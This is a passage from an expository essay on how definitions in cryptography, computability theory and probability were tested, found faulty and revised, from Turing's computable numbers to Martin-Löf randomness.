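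Some faults come to light without an attacker. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a man who wanted to prove that an operating system had no leaks, and had a formula that was supposed to express this. Lipton showed him that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would establish nothing about his system. Lipton expected him to be shocked, but the man just said that they would have to find another formula.

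The definition of a good hash function that seems natural has the opposite problem, because no hash function satisfies it. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one of, say, 160 bits. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find a *collision*, meaning two different strings with the same output, so the definition requires that no efficient program outputs one. But there are twice as many 161-bit strings as there are possible outputs, so collisions must exist. For any collision there is also a very short program that prints it, and that program exists even if nobody knows how to write it.

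The usual repair is to define security for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random, because a program that prints a collision for one member won't help with the others. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, objects that real hash functions such as SHA-1 don't come in families. As a student he had read in a 1987 paper by Ivan Damgård that families were necessary, and he considered this beyond dispute. In 2006 he pointed out that one can keep a single hash function and restate the theorems so that each gives an explicit method for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision. Proving only that an attack implies the existence of a collision-finding program is useless, since such a program exists anyway. With an explicit method, anyone who had an attack could produce a collision, so as long as nobody can find a collision, nobody can break the protocol.

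People would also like to *obfuscate* programs, so that others can run a published program without understanding how it works. The most natural definition, *black-box obfuscation*, requires that the obfuscated code reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running the program on chosen inputs. Cryptographers have known since 2001 that no method achieves this for all programs. Consider two programs that contain the same two long random passwords, a and b.

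- Program C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only run C and D on chosen inputs would have to guess a password to get anything but 0 from either, so they couldn't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. Someone who has the code of both, however well obfuscated, can give C's code to D as input. D will output 1, which reveals that C doesn't always output 0. One can combine C and D into a single program, so the problem isn't limited to pairs.

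A weaker definition, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. The argument about C and D doesn't refute this, because C and the program that always outputs 0 give different outputs on input a. Someone with unlimited time could satisfy the weaker definition by listing all programs of that size and publishing the first one that gives the right outputs, but satisfying it efficiently is hard. Koblitz and Menezes describe a burst of work after 2013, when a new mathematical tool seemed to make this and much else possible. Other researchers then showed that four versions of the assumption behind the tool were false, and broke several obfuscation schemes. These failures were in the assumptions, not the definition, so people could keep using it with other schemes.

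### Do security proofs give false assurance?

Koblitz and Menezes would prefer to call such results "arguments". They think the word "proof" does harm, because non-specialists may take it to mean certainty and see no point in studying a protocol any further. They don't reject the proofs themselves, which they say make designers more precise, rule out some kinds of attack and sometimes reveal a weak point.

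One of their examples is Bluetooth. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, each of which has two coordinates. The owner then compares six-digit numbers on the two screens to check that nobody has interfered. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell, who co-wrote the textbook that discusses the key-recovery definition, published a security proof of this procedure. In his model the six-digit number depended on both coordinates, but in real devices it depended on only one. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found that by changing the other coordinate they could learn the key a quarter of the time.

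Rogaway had defended unrealistic models in 2004 against different critics, who objected to proofs that treat a hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can consult (the *random-oracle model*). He replied that the critics' own standard model was unrealistic too, since real computers take time, use power and leak radiation. He wrote that all models contain false assumptions, "and yet, somehow, they often work".

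This is a good defence of using models in research, but it doesn't answer the charge of false assurance. Rogaway knew which assumptions were false, but a reader relying on Krawczyk's statement that current implementations were safe might not. The assumptions also aren't equally harmless. Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio's *An Uninstantiable Random-Oracle-Model Scheme for a Hybrid-Encryption Problem* describes a simple scheme for a practical purpose that is provably secure in the random-oracle model and insecure with every real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes nevertheless think that this model has a better record than models which, like Lindell's, ignore the details of the mathematical objects in the protocol.

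Making the model more realistic does not always solve the problem. After the power-measurement attacks on smart cards, theorists developed definitions that allow for leaks. These typically assume a limit on how much leaks, such as half the bits of the key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit, because it depends on how the device is built and how close an attacker can get to it. They also warn that schemes designed to meet these definitions are more complicated and so offer more places to attack.

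Their evidence consists mostly of failures. Besides the cases above, they list thirteen kinds of protocol for which someone found a fault in the definition behind a published proof. This shows that the problem is common, but not how often proofs mislead people. Protocols without proofs also fail. The claim that proofs discourage further study is more plausible for Bluetooth than for TLS. Researchers published attacks on TLS two years after the 2001 proof and two years after the 2011 proof, so people were evidently still looking for faults.

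A more specific danger is that designers will remove whatever the proof doesn't need. When Krawczyk redesigned an existing key-agreement protocol, he made it faster by dropping a check that his proof didn't seem to need. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and without it some versions of the new protocol were open to that attack again. His proof also contained mistakes, so the definition wasn't solely to blame. But this is a mild form of what worries Wentworth. Once people design a system to satisfy a definition, they have a reason to cut any protection that the definition doesn't require.

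Rogaway expected that people would eventually find the faults in an important definition. In cryptography they mostly have, but often only after deployment. Rackoff could refute the session-key definition soon after publication because he needed only the definition and an example. Nobody could have found the padding problem in TLS by studying Krawczyk's definition and proof, because the padding wasn't in them. Someone had to look at what real servers did with a bad message, and by then people were already relying on those servers.

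## Is there one right definition to reach? Computability

Cryptographers are still revising their definitions of security, but logicians have not had to change which functions count as computable since they settled the question in the 1930s. They tried several definitions of what a person can compute by following definite rules, and the ones they kept all pick out the same functions. Computability is therefore the best candidate for a counterexample to the view that a vague idea never has a single correct replacement.

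People had used step-by-step methods since at least Euclid without defining what a method is. You can show someone a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers without such a definition. But to prove that *no* method exists for some problem, you have to know what counts as a method. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid (the *decision problem*), and nobody could have proved that there isn't one without first defining "procedure".

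### Primitive recursion is too narrow

Many functions in arithmetic have a definition that gives the value at 0 and a rule for getting each value from the one before. Multiplication is an example:

0 × y = 0
(x + 1) × y = (x × y) + y.

The *primitive recursive* functions are those one can build from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, by substitution and by definitions of this kind. Kurt Gödel used them in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems. They are all computable, and they include nearly every function of ordinary arithmetic.

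But they don't include every computable function. Ackermann published a counterexample in 1928, and a later, simpler version of it has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

| m | A(m, 0) | A(m, 1) | A(m, 2) | In general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | n + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2n + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 |
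| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 | a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 |

Anyone with enough time and paper can work out these values, because each use of a rule either lowers the first number or keeps it and lowers the second. But each row comes from repeating the operation in the row above, so the rows grow faster and faster. A primitive recursive function nests a fixed number of such repetitions, and one can prove that some row m outgrows it. If A(n, n) were primitive recursive, some m would satisfy A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible.

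Another argument, which doesn't depend on growth, starts by listing all the primitive recursive definitions of functions of one variable as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can compute g(n) by finding the nth definition, applying it to n and adding 1, but g differs from every function on the list. This *diagonal argument* seems to work against any definition of computability.

### Lambda-definability

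In the autumn of 1931, Alonzo Church taught a course at Princeton on a new system of logic, which he hoped would be a paradox-free foundation for mathematics. Its notation for functions used the Greek letter lambda. For example, λx[x² + 1] is the function that takes x to x² + 1. Applying it to 3 means replacing x with 3, which gives 10.

Church represented the number n as the operation of applying a function n times, so 2 is λfx.f(f(x)) and 3 is λfx.f(f(f(x))). To add one, you apply the function once more. To add n to m, you add one to m, n times. Subtracting one is harder, and Church had nearly convinced himself that it was impossible. His student Stephen Kleene found a way early in 1932, in a dentist's office, as Kleene recalls in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981). Start with the triple (1, 1, 1) and keep replacing (a, b, c) with (b, c, c + 1). This gives

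(1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), …

After n steps the first entry is n − 1, except that it is 1 when n = 1 (Church's numbers started at 1).

A function is *lambda-definable* if someone can write it in the lambda calculus and compute its values by substitution alone. Kleene kept finding that the computable functions he thought of were lambda-definable, and Church eventually proposed that all computable functions are. Kleene tried to refute this with a diagonal argument. He would list the lambda formulas and define a function g whose value at each n differed from the value of the nth formula at n. But some lambda formulas give no value for some inputs, because the substitutions never end. To compute g(n), one would first have to remove those formulas from the list, and Kleene saw that there was no effective way to do that. He became a supporter of the proposal overnight.

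Meanwhile Church's logic turned out to be inconsistent. In 1932 he had written to Gödel that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia Mathematica*, then the best-known system, was that people had worked with it for years without finding a contradiction. He argued that the same amount of work on his own system would provide the same evidence (Zach quotes the letter in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*). Kleene then did much of that work, and in the spring of 1934 he and J. Barkley Rosser used it to derive a contradiction.

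Kleene had already submitted his thesis for publication and had to rewrite it. He kept the parts he and Rosser had needed for the contradiction, along with the whole theory of lambda-definability, which doesn't use the faulty axioms. That theory rests on a theorem of Church and Rosser, which implies that doing the substitutions in a different order can't lead to a different final result. As with Frege's arithmetic, part of an inconsistent system was sound, and here people could separate it from the rest within months.

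### Gödel's verdict

Gödel was visiting Princeton at the time, and he regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church later wrote to Kleene. Church replied that if Gödel suggested any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability covered it.

In lectures that spring Gödel introduced the *general recursive* functions, adapting a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. One writes down a set of equations for a function. The function is general recursive if, for every input, one can derive exactly one value by putting numbers in place of variables and replacing equals with equals. Ackermann's rules qualify. For example,

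A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3.

Zach notes that Gödel at first meant his definition of the general recursive functions only as an account of recursion, not of everything computable. Gödel wrote in 1965 that in 1934 he hadn't been convinced it covered all possible recursions. But Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones.

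Kleene also showed that adding a single search to primitive recursion is enough to produce any general recursive function. The search is for the smallest number that, roughly, encodes a finished calculation of the function's value. Checking a given number takes only primitive recursion, but nobody can say in advance how long the search will last. The work on primitive recursion therefore remained useful as part of the new theory.

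Church now restated his proposal in terms of general recursive functions, and in 1936 he used it to prove that no procedure solves the decision problem. Gödel still wasn't persuaded. Church had argued that a computation is a series of steps, and that if every step is recursive, so is the whole computation. Soare, in *Computability and Recursion*, calls it a fatal weakness that Church assumed without argument that the steps are recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* is less critical of Church and finds nothing circular in his reasoning. It quotes a letter in which Church told a doubter that a computable function outside his class would require an "utterly new principle of logic", because no system anyone had proposed could prove all of the function's values. This is good evidence about the systems that existed in the 1930s, but as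 the logician Robin Gandy objected, it doesn't show that nobody will ever invent a system with a new kind of step.

### Turing's analysis of a human computer

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who does calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) analysed what such a person does. He assumed that the person writes symbols in squares on a strip of paper, and argued for several limits on what the person can do.

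- There are only finitely many different symbols, since with infinitely many some would be too similar to tell apart.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. You can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- The person has only finitely many "states of mind" that matter to the calculation, again because some of an infinite number would be too easy to confuse.
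- In one step, the person changes at most one symbol or looks at squares a limited distance away.
- The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

Anyone uneasy about states of mind can replace them with notes, by imagining that the person takes a break after every step and writes down how to carry on.

Turing described a simple machine, with a tape and a finite table of instructions, that can reproduce each of these steps. So some Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute in this way. The converse is easy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out, because a person can follow the machine's table without any insight or ingenuity, so the definition can't be too wide. It could still have been too narrow, but Turing's analysis rules that out by covering every possible calculation of this kind at once.

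Turing heard about the Princeton work as he was about to send off his paper, and he added a sketch of a proof that his definition agrees with lambda-definability. Church had already published a proof that no lambda-definable function solves the decision problem. Because the definitions agree, his result also means that no Turing machine can solve it.

Gödel accepted Turing's definition, even though it picks out exactly the functions that Church had proposed two years before. He later wrote that he was "completely convinced only by Turing's paper". Church's definition, lambda-definability, had covered the computable functions people had tried, but nobody could explain why it should cover the next one. Turing gave a reason that applied even to functions nobody had thought of yet. Kleene and Church both found his account the most persuasive of the three equivalent definitions, and Church thought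 one could see that it was right without first proving any theorems. The logician Martin Davis told Kleene he thought the equivalence proofs, together with Turing's arguments, had won Gödel over.

Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that these are the right functions but denies that Turing's work explains what computability is. Turing machines handle symbols, so we have to match symbols with numbers to say which function of *numbers* a machine computes. Suppose the numeral for each program ended in 1 if the program eventually stopped and in 0 if it didn't. A machine could then tell which programs stop by reading the last symbol, although logicians have proved that no general method exists. To exclude such notations, we have to require that people can compute the matching, which Rescorla finds circular. The objection hardly matters to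 someone who uses ordinary numerals, but it shows that people can agree on which functions are computable and still disagree about whether anyone has analysed the concept.

### A fault in Turing's definition of computable numbers

Turing's paper was mainly about real numbers, the ones with infinite decimals. He called a number computable if a machine can write out its digits one after another. (He used binary, but the problem is the same in decimals.)

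Suppose one machine is writing 0.333… and another is writing 0.666…, and you want a third machine to read their digits and write the sum. If the pattern continues forever, the sum is 1, and the machine can write either 0.999… or 1.000…. But at any point it has read only finitely many digits. If the first number later has a 4 instead of a 3, the sum is greater than 1 and has to begin with 1. If it has a 2 there, the sum is less than 1 and has to begin with 0. So while the pattern continues, the machine can't safely write the first digit, no matter how many digits it has read.

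In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) use a similar sum to prove that no program for adding infinite decimals always works. Given any such program, one can write a second program that produces 0.666… while running the adding program on 0.333… and the second program's own output. If the adding program's answer begins with 0, the second program switches to 7s, which makes the sum greater than 1. If the answer begins with 1, it switches to 5s, which makes the sum less than 1. The adding program is wrong in both cases, and it also fails if it never writes a digit.

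Turing noticed the difficulty himself and dealt with it about a year later in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction*. A rule for approximating a number as closely as you like guarantees that *some* machine writes its digits, but no general method finds that machine from the rule. For example, people can approximate Euler's constant, which is about 0.577, very well. Turing could prove that some machine writes its binary digits, but he couldn't describe one, because nobody in 1937 knew whether the constant was a fraction with a power of two as its denominator.

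His repair was to change how a sequence of binary digits represents a number. Apart from its whole-number part, the number is now

±(2/3) ± (2/3)² ± (2/3)³ ± …,

with a plus sign for each 1 and a minus sign for each 0. If the first digit is 1, the later ones can still bring the total anywhere between −2/3 and 2. If it is 0, they can bring it anywhere between −2 and 2/3. These ranges overlap, so for a number close to 0 either first digit will do, and a rough approximation is always enough to choose one. In ordinary binary, the numbers that begin 0.0 and those that begin 0.1 meet only at ½, and a machine can get stuck there. Turing credited the idea of overlapping ranges to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

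Both definitions pick out the same numbers, so a search for a number that Turing had wrongly included or left out would never have exposed the fault. It appears only when someone calculates *with* the numbers. Today the usual definition requires a program that, for every n, gives a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the number. According to Avigad and Brattka's *Computability and analysis* (2012), Émile Borel proposed something close to this around 1912 and argued that decimals have no special theoretical importance. His version improved on Turing's by not depending on decimals, but it was vaguer because he had no exact definition of a procedure.

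The fault did little harm, because the results about problems that no machine can solve hold under either definition. Turing had hoped to rebuild the theory of real functions on his computable numbers, but, as Hodges notes in *Alan Turing* (2007), he took this no further after the correction, and others developed the subject.

### Polynomial time as a definition of "feasible"

Turing's definition sets no limit on how long a calculation can take. A(4, 3) is computable, even though it has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the 1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed that a calculation is feasible if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n.

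As an account of what people can compute in practice, this is both too wide and too narrow. It includes a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. Even when n is only 2, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

It also excludes some methods that work well. Companies use the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, for problems such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods. It is fast on most problems that come up in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method always solves these problems in polynomial time, but in practice it was much slower than the simplex method.

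Edmonds had already warned in 1965 that it would be unfortunate if a rigid criterion held back practical work on methods that don't meet it. People keep the definition mainly because when one polynomial-time method uses another as a step, the combination still takes polynomial time. A stricter limit such as n³ doesn't have this property, because a method that takes n³ steps can produce an output of length n³, and a second method could then take (n³)³ = n⁹ steps to process it.

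The definition also doesn't depend on the kind of machine, as long as it is an ordinary, non-quantum one. To check whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, a Turing machine needs about n steps with two tapes and about n² with one, and both are polynomial. And when people find a polynomial-time method for a problem they care about, the power is usually small, or someone soon reduces it. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time alternative to the simplex method that was also fast in practice.

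This is the trade Carnap described, in which a definition gives up some similarity to the original concept to become more fruitful. It works because people know what they have given up. An engineer with a deadline, for example, can time the program instead of relying on the definition.

### How much agreement proves

Many later definitions of computability also turned out to define the same functions as Turing's. Soare cites Gandy's observation that even the operations Charles Babbage planned for his Analytical Engine in the 1830s would compute the same functions, given unlimited memory. If "computable" had open texture in the way "same size" did, we would expect at least two reasonable ways of making it exact to give different answers. Nobody has found such a pair for functions of whole numbers.

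The definitions were less independent than their number suggests. Church, Kleene and Gödel were all in Princeton and knew one another's work. In 1936 Emil Post published an idea very like Turing's without knowing of Turing's paper, but he knew about the work at Princeton. Turing is the clearest case of someone arriving at the same class by a separate route.

Definitions can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. In 1932 Kleene tried several variations on primitive recursion, and logicians later showed that some of them define only the primitive recursive functions. Someone who had compared only those variations might have thought this was the right class, even though it leaves out Ackermann's function, which is computable. The diagonal argument also gives a computable function outside the class. It does not do so for Turing's class, which Gödel considered "a kind of miracle".

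Different machine models also give the same class of polynomial-time functions, yet that class doesn't match what people mean by "feasible". Such agreement is strong evidence that a class of functions doesn't depend on anyone's choice of notation or machine. Showing that it is also the class people had in mind requires an argument like Turing's, which starts from what they meant.

Church could not have offered this evidence when he first proposed his definition, because there was nothing yet to compare lambda-definability with. Gödel's doubts were reasonable then, and they led to a second definition. But if Church and Kleene had waited to prove their theorems until Gödel was satisfied, they would have lost about two years, and Turing would have had no theory of lambda-definability to check his own definition against.

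## Do theorems outlive the definition? Probability and randomness

Probability is a better test than computability of whether theorems survive a change of definition, because logicians never changed which functions count as computable. Mathematicians have replaced the definition of probability twice, and students still learn the rules that Abraham de Moivre derived from the original definition in 1718.

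### Equally likely cases

Jacob Bernoulli and de Moivre defined the probability of an event as the fraction of equally likely cases in which it happens. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, and three of these (4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4) add up to 10, so the probability of a 10 is 3/36, or 1/12.

De Moivre got two rules from this by counting. If A and B can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, because no case belongs to both. The multiplication rule comes from the fact that

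(cases with A and B)/(all cases) = (cases with A)/(all cases) × (cases with A and B)/(cases with A).

The probability of both A and B is therefore the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens. For drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, that is 4/52 × 3/51 = 1/221.

"Equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. The definition is also too narrow, since the faces of a loaded die aren't equally likely, yet a gambler can learn how often the die shows a six. Mathematicians knew about both faults and kept using the definition. Henri Poincaré wrote in a textbook that one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability, but he still derived both rules there in the usual way.

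Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, think the definition is easier to defend than its critics allowed. French and Russian mathematicians combined it with the principle that an event of very small probability, if singled out in advance, will not happen. Suppose you assume a die is fair and predict that it won't show fifty sixes in a row. If it does, you can conclude that the faces weren't equally likely. So people could test whether cases were equally likely, even though they couldn't define "equally likely" without circularity.

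### Three answers to one question

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that this principle doesn't solve. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. If you then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? If the circle has radius 1, each side is ½ from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre than that.

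- Choose the two ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a direction, and then a distance from the centre between 0 and 1. The chord is longer if the distance is below ½, so the answer is 1/2.
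- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of radius ½, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats different cases as equally likely, and the classical definition gives no reason to prefer one method over the others. But de Moivre's rules hold under all three. For example, the probabilities of a longer chord and a shorter one always add up to 1.

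### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should be about random sequences, much as geometry is about lines and planes. He called such a sequence a *collective*. For a coin, a collective is an infinite sequence of heads and tails that satisfies two axioms.

1. The proportion of heads in the first n tosses approaches a limit p as n grows.
2. The limit is the same in any infinite subsequence that someone picks out with a *selection rule*, which decides whether to include each toss by looking only at the tosses before it.

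The probability of heads is p. This definition covers loaded coins and dice, and it makes the answer to Bertrand's question depend on which method of drawing chords you repeat. The second axiom excludes sequences like 101010…, where 1 stands for heads. Half of the tosses are heads, but someone who bets only on every other toss can win every time. Von Mises had in mind the many gamblers whose systems for beating the casino had failed.

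He used collectives to calculate further probabilities. For instance, if the frequency of heads in a collective has a limit of 0.6, and we split the collective into groups of three tosses and replace each group with its majority result, the frequency of heads in the new sequence has a limit of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

### Which rules to allow

Von Mises knew he hadn't shown that collectives exist. If every possible selection rule counts, the only collectives are trivial ones, such as all heads. For any sequence of tosses, let S be the set of positions where it has tails. The rule "select a toss if its position is in S" uses only the toss's position, not its outcome, so von Mises's axiom allows it. But it selects only tails. Nobody watching the tosses could know S in advance, but the rule still exists, just as a short program that prints a hash collision exists even if nobody can write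 it.

Between 1928 and 1935 Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few tosses, such as "select the toss after three heads in a row". That definition is too wide, because it admits sequences whose digits can all be worked out in advance. Kuyper (2018), in *An introduction to (algorithmic) randomness*, gives the example of writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Von Mises rejected the suggestions because he didn't think a predictable sequence could be random.

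Abraham Wald heard Popper present his version at a Vienna seminar in February 1935 and immediately proposed another. He allowed any *countable* list of rules, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The restriction is mild, because any one formal language can express only countably many rules. With a fair coin, a given rule has probability 0 of changing the limit. Countably many events of probability 0 still have a total probability of 0, so almost every sequence passes the whole list. In 1940 Alonzo Church chose the list of all computable rules. No program can generate a collective in Church's sense, because a selection rule could run the same program to compute each term in advance.

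Wald also showed how to build a collective from a list of rules. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain his method for a finite list. Before each toss, note which rules would select it. The first time a particular combination of rules comes up, write 1. The second time, write 0, and keep alternating. Suppose the only rule is "select the toss after each head". It doesn't select the first toss, so write 1. It selects the second toss, for the first time, so write 1 again. It also selects the third, so write 0. Carrying on gives

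1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 …

The rule selects the second, third, sixth and seventh tosses and so on, which are 1, 0, 1, 0…, so the limiting frequency of 1s is still ½. A longer list of rules produces a less obvious pattern.

### Ville's theorem

In that sequence, heads never fall behind tails. Jean Ville, a French student who attended the same seminar, proved in his 1939 thesis that no countable list of rules can prevent this. For every such list there is a sequence in which

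- the proportion of heads approaches ½,
- it also approaches ½ in every infinite subsequence that a rule on the list selects, and
- heads never fall behind tails at any point.

*Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein) gives a simpler proof than Ville's, with heads and tails swapped. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) points out that Ville's theorem follows easily from Wald's construction, though neither Wald nor Ville remarked on this.

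For a fair coin, the probability that heads never fall behind tails is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.08% over a million, and it shrinks towards 0 as the tosses continue. By a stronger theorem, the *law of the iterated logarithm*, with probability 1 the number of heads in n tosses exceeds n/2 by nearly √(½ n ln ln n) infinitely often and falls short of it by nearly as much infinitely often. For a million tosses, √(½ n ln ln n) is about 1,150. Ville's sequence violates this law because its number of heads never falls below n/2.

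Adding more rules doesn't help, because Ville's theorem applies to the longer list as well. A rule that selects the next toss whenever heads and tails are level would exclude 11001100…, since the selected toss is always heads. If the list has a rule like this for every possible lead, the lead of heads in Ville's sequence has to grow without limit, but it can grow slowly enough for the proportion of heads to approach ½.

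A gambler can profit from such a sequence by betting $1 on heads every time. Starting with $1, the gambler always has $1 plus the current lead. Von Mises's axiom doesn't exclude this because the profit *per toss* approaches 0. Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies. The gambler starts with a fixed sum, chooses how much to bet and on which side, and can never bet more than they have. If m(x) is the gambler's money after the results x, then at even odds

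m(x) = ½ m(x, then heads) + ½ m(x, then tails).

Ville called a function with this property a *martingale*. He showed that for any set of sequences with probability 0, some strategy makes unlimited money on every sequence in the set. A definition based on strategies can therefore exclude any given property of probability 0, whereas a definition based on selection rules cannot exclude some of these properties.

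### How von Mises and Wald replied

Ville had announced his result without proof in 1936. William Feller reviewed it in two sentences and made clear that he couldn't see why anyone would want to prove it. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, Maurice Fréchet used the result in a broader attack on collectives. Wald protested that people who had criticised the theory for excluding too many sequences were now criticising it for excluding too few. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his axioms.

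Their defence was that probability is an applied subject, and any application involves only finitely many selection rules. This is reasonable if the axioms are only meant to give probability a meaning, because Ville's sequence does have a stable proportion of heads. But it doesn't work if the axioms are meant to define which sequences are random. They then have the same fault as the students' definition of secure encryption, which gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

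Wald also proposed repairing the definition by adding selection rules that have probability 0 of selecting infinitely many tosses of a fair coin, and requiring that these rules select only finitely many terms from a collective. Bienvenu and colleagues note that if the rules are computable, this gives exactly the definition that Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. As far as they know, neither Wald nor anyone else developed the idea further. Church's 1940 paper doesn't mention Ville.

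### Kolmogorov's axioms

By then most probabilists no longer thought they needed a definition of a random sequence. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov had published axioms that say nothing about one. They start with a set E of possible outcomes and a family of subsets of E, the events. Each event A has a number P(A), its probability. Apart from some conditions on which subsets count as events, the axioms are:

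- P(A) is never negative.
- P(E) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B have no outcome in common.
- If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are events, each contained in the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0.

Kolmogorov defined the probability of B given A as P(A and B)/P(A), so the multiplication rule is true by definition.

Anyone who uses the axioms has to get the probabilities from somewhere else. Loaded dice are therefore no problem, and Bertrand's question becomes three questions, each with a different P. Ville's sequence is no longer a counterexample, because it belongs to a set of outcomes with probability 0. Kolmogorov explained separately how to apply the theory. In a long series of trials, an event's frequency should be close to its probability, and an event of very small probability should not happen on a single trial. He said he had largely followed von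 Mises in this explanation.

Shafer and Vovk show that little of this was new. Georg Bohlmann had called de Moivre's rules axioms in 1901, and Fréchet thought that all the ingredients had been available since 1909. In 1922 Evgeny Slutsky had suggested taking the word "probability" out of the mathematics and calling the numbers "valences", so that probability would be only one interpretation of them, but Kolmogorov kept the old word. Slutsky's suggestion resembles McDermott's advice to rename a program's "understand" loop "G0034".

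Kolmogorov's axioms had faults too. In 1948 Jean Dieudonné gave an example in which conditional probabilities, as Kolmogorov defined them, don't form a probability distribution, and mathematicians responded by restricting the kinds of space they considered. Lakatos would have called this exception-barring. According to Shafer and Vovk, such gaps only helped the theory, because they gave younger mathematicians exciting work to do.

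### Martin-Löf's definition

Kolmogorov returned to random sequences in the 1960s, and in 1965 he proposed that a finite string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Martin-Löf, a Swedish student in Moscow that year, tried to extend this to infinite sequences by requiring every initial stretch to be as hard to compress as possible, up to a fixed margin. He found that no sequence meets this requirement, because some initial stretches always compress too well.

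His next idea was that a random sequence should have no property of probability 0. Taken literally, this is impossible as well, because every sequence has the property of being that exact sequence, which has probability 0. Martin-Löf therefore counted only the properties that a program can test for. Given any ε > 0, the program lists finite strings whose total probability is at most ε, and every sequence with the property begins with one of them. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it has no such property. There are only countably many programs, so a fair coin produces a random sequence with probability 1.

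This excludes Ville's sequence. If ε is 1%, a program can list every string of 6,400 tosses in which heads never fall behind tails, because the total probability of these strings is just under 1%. For a smaller ε, it lists longer strings. The program can therefore test for this property, and no random sequence has it.

The thirty-year delay after Ville's announcement seems to have done little harm. Nobody's calculations depended on a definition of a random sequence, and Joseph Doob had meanwhile made martingales an important part of ordinary probability theory. The main drawback was that people had to rediscover earlier ideas. Martin-Löf didn't know the work of Wald, Church or Ville when he found his definition.

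### Why rival definitions remain

Claus-Peter Schnorr soon proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no gambler of a certain kind can make unlimited money betting on it. A program need only be able to approximate this gambler's money from below, even if there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. Schnorr saw no reason to allow strategies that nobody could compute, so he thought Martin-Löf's definition excluded too many sequences.

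He considered two alternatives. One, now called *computable randomness*, requires only that no computable betting strategy makes unlimited money on the sequence. The other, *Schnorr randomness*, excludes a sequence only if there is also a computable guarantee of how fast the winnings grow. Each admits some sequences that the stricter definitions exclude. All three definitions exclude Ville's sequence, because a program can compute the exact probability of the strings in which heads never fall behind tails.

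Kuyper favours Martin-Löf's definition because nobody knows of a counterexample and because many other definitions turned out to be equivalent to it. For example, a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when no program can compress its initial segments much, if the programs are of a slightly different kind from Kolmogorov's. This argument resembles the one about computability but is weaker, because Schnorr's definitions are also reasonable and aren't equivalent to Martin-Löf's.

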